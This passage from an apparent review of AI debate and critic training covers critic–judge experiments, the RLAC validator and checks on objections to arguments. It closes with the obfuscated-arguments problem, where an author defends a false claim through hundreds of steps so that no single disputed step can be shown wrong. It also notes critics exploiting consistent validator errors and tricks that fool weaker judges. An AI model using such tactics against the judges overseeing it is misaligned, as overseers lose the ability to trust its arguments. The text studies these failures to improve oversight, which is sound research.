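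| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this alone doesn't explain where the critic helped. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but individual debates show how testing the critic's claims helps.

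In one success, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected only totals smaller than n, and the judge initially accepted it after testing the sample inputs. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a total of 3 is impossible for three nodes, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the three-node example and changed its verdict.

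In one failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for this case, and it confidently rejected the objection.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs where the critic helped, further rounds left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. The size of the benefit is less certain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, which made its verdicts unusually poor when there was no critic.

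These critics could agree with the author and earned no reward for disagreeing. A debate-trained critic, however, objects to nearly everything, so the judge can't learn anything from which side it takes. Its reasons can still help, but only if the judge checks them. As a judge, gpt-oss-20B did its own checks in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 31% with one, which suggests that some judges check less when they have a critique to summarise.

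### A validator that checks the objection

A trainer can check the critic's claim instead of asking a judge which side was more convincing. *RLAC* (2025) does this for short biographies and for programs. The critic picks out one statement in a biography as false. A tool called the validator confirms that the statement is in the biography and compares it with Wikipedia. If the statement is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the author gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. For programs, the critic proposes an input on which the program is expected to fail.

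With Qwen3-8B as the author, writing eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000. The training needed fewer checks because the critic directed the validator to the statements most likely to be wrong.

The researchers also tried replacing the validator's findings with random ones, and keeping the critic fixed while the author learned. These are the results for the smaller Qwen3-4B:

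| Training | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random findings | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic that learns | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

With random findings, the author became slightly worse than the untrained model, so the critic did not help without an informed validator. The author had the highest share of correct facts with the fixed critic, partly because it learned to say less. With the critic that kept learning, the author wrote more correct facts than before training and less than half as many false ones.

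Other evidence on whether a critic needs to learn is mixed. Using DeepMind's fixed critics was no better than using no critic. But in a study by Gould and colleagues, cited by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, adding a critic made verdicts more accurate, and optimising the critic improved accuracy only a little more. The researchers approximated training by picking the best of many samples.

The validator discourages false accusations by giving them no reward, but it doesn't teach the critic to stay silent when a text has no errors. The critic must always make an accusation, and every accusation about an error-free biography fails. Because training compares successful and failed accusations about the same text, the critic learns nothing from error-free biographies.

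### What could check an objection to an argument

No reference work lists the flaws in a philosophical argument, but a trainer can divide the validator's job into narrower questions:

- Does the text contain the passage that the objection quotes? A program can check this, and it would have caught the quotations that DeepMind's critics invented.
- Does the text mean what the objection takes it to mean? The bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument fails here.
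- If the objection's own claims were true, would they damage the argument? This resembles the second grader's task in proof grading.
- Are the objection's own claims true?

Objection B, that a smaller model can't understand a larger one, passes the first three checks. It fails only the last check, which requires knowledge that isn't in the text.

For that question, the trainer still needs experts or a judge fitted to their ratings. A validator doesn't have to be perfect, though. *RLAC* used an imperfect one to check programs, and the author model still improved. Occasional random errors would probably do less harm than consistent ones, which the critic can learn to exploit.

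To measure progress on tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models and using a more powerful judge that isn't involved in the training as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge used in training, but not tricks that work on both judges, as the refusals did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### Obfuscated arguments

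The discussion so far assumes that the critic can find any flaw in an argument, but sometimes a critic has good evidence that a conclusion is false and can't say which step is wrong. Debate researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It can arise even if the critic is honest and the judge never makes a mistake.

For example, a quick test can prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, and finding them may be beyond any existing computer. Suppose an author claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims must be false. The critic picks a range to dispute, the author divides that range in turn, and they continue until the judge has a single division to check. A critic that doesn't know the factors will almost certainly pick a range without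 one along the way, and the final division will support the author.

Here the critic could win by showing the judge the quick test, but an argument about AI safety usually has no such test. Suppose a developer defends the monitoring proposal with 200 separate steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^200, or about 13%. But if the critic disputes a particular step, that step is sound 99% of the time, and a careful judge will side with the developer. The developer therefore wins nearly every debate, even though the argument has an 87% chance of containing at least one false step.

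The critic could say that one of the steps is probably false. That would be correct here, but the same could be said of any long argument, and LMCA's rubric gives almost no credit for such complaints. In a later version of the game, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates the probability that each step is true instead of finding the false one. This lets an honest opponent express doubt about the whole argument, if its estimates are good.

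DeepMind's word limits would make the problem worse, since they apply to the critic's objections and the author's replies but not to the original answer. An author could present 200 steps to a critic limited to 100 words. Limiting the original answer too would help the critic but might make the answer worse. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton had an author write its solutions in short numbered steps, with no critic involved, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with free-form solutions.
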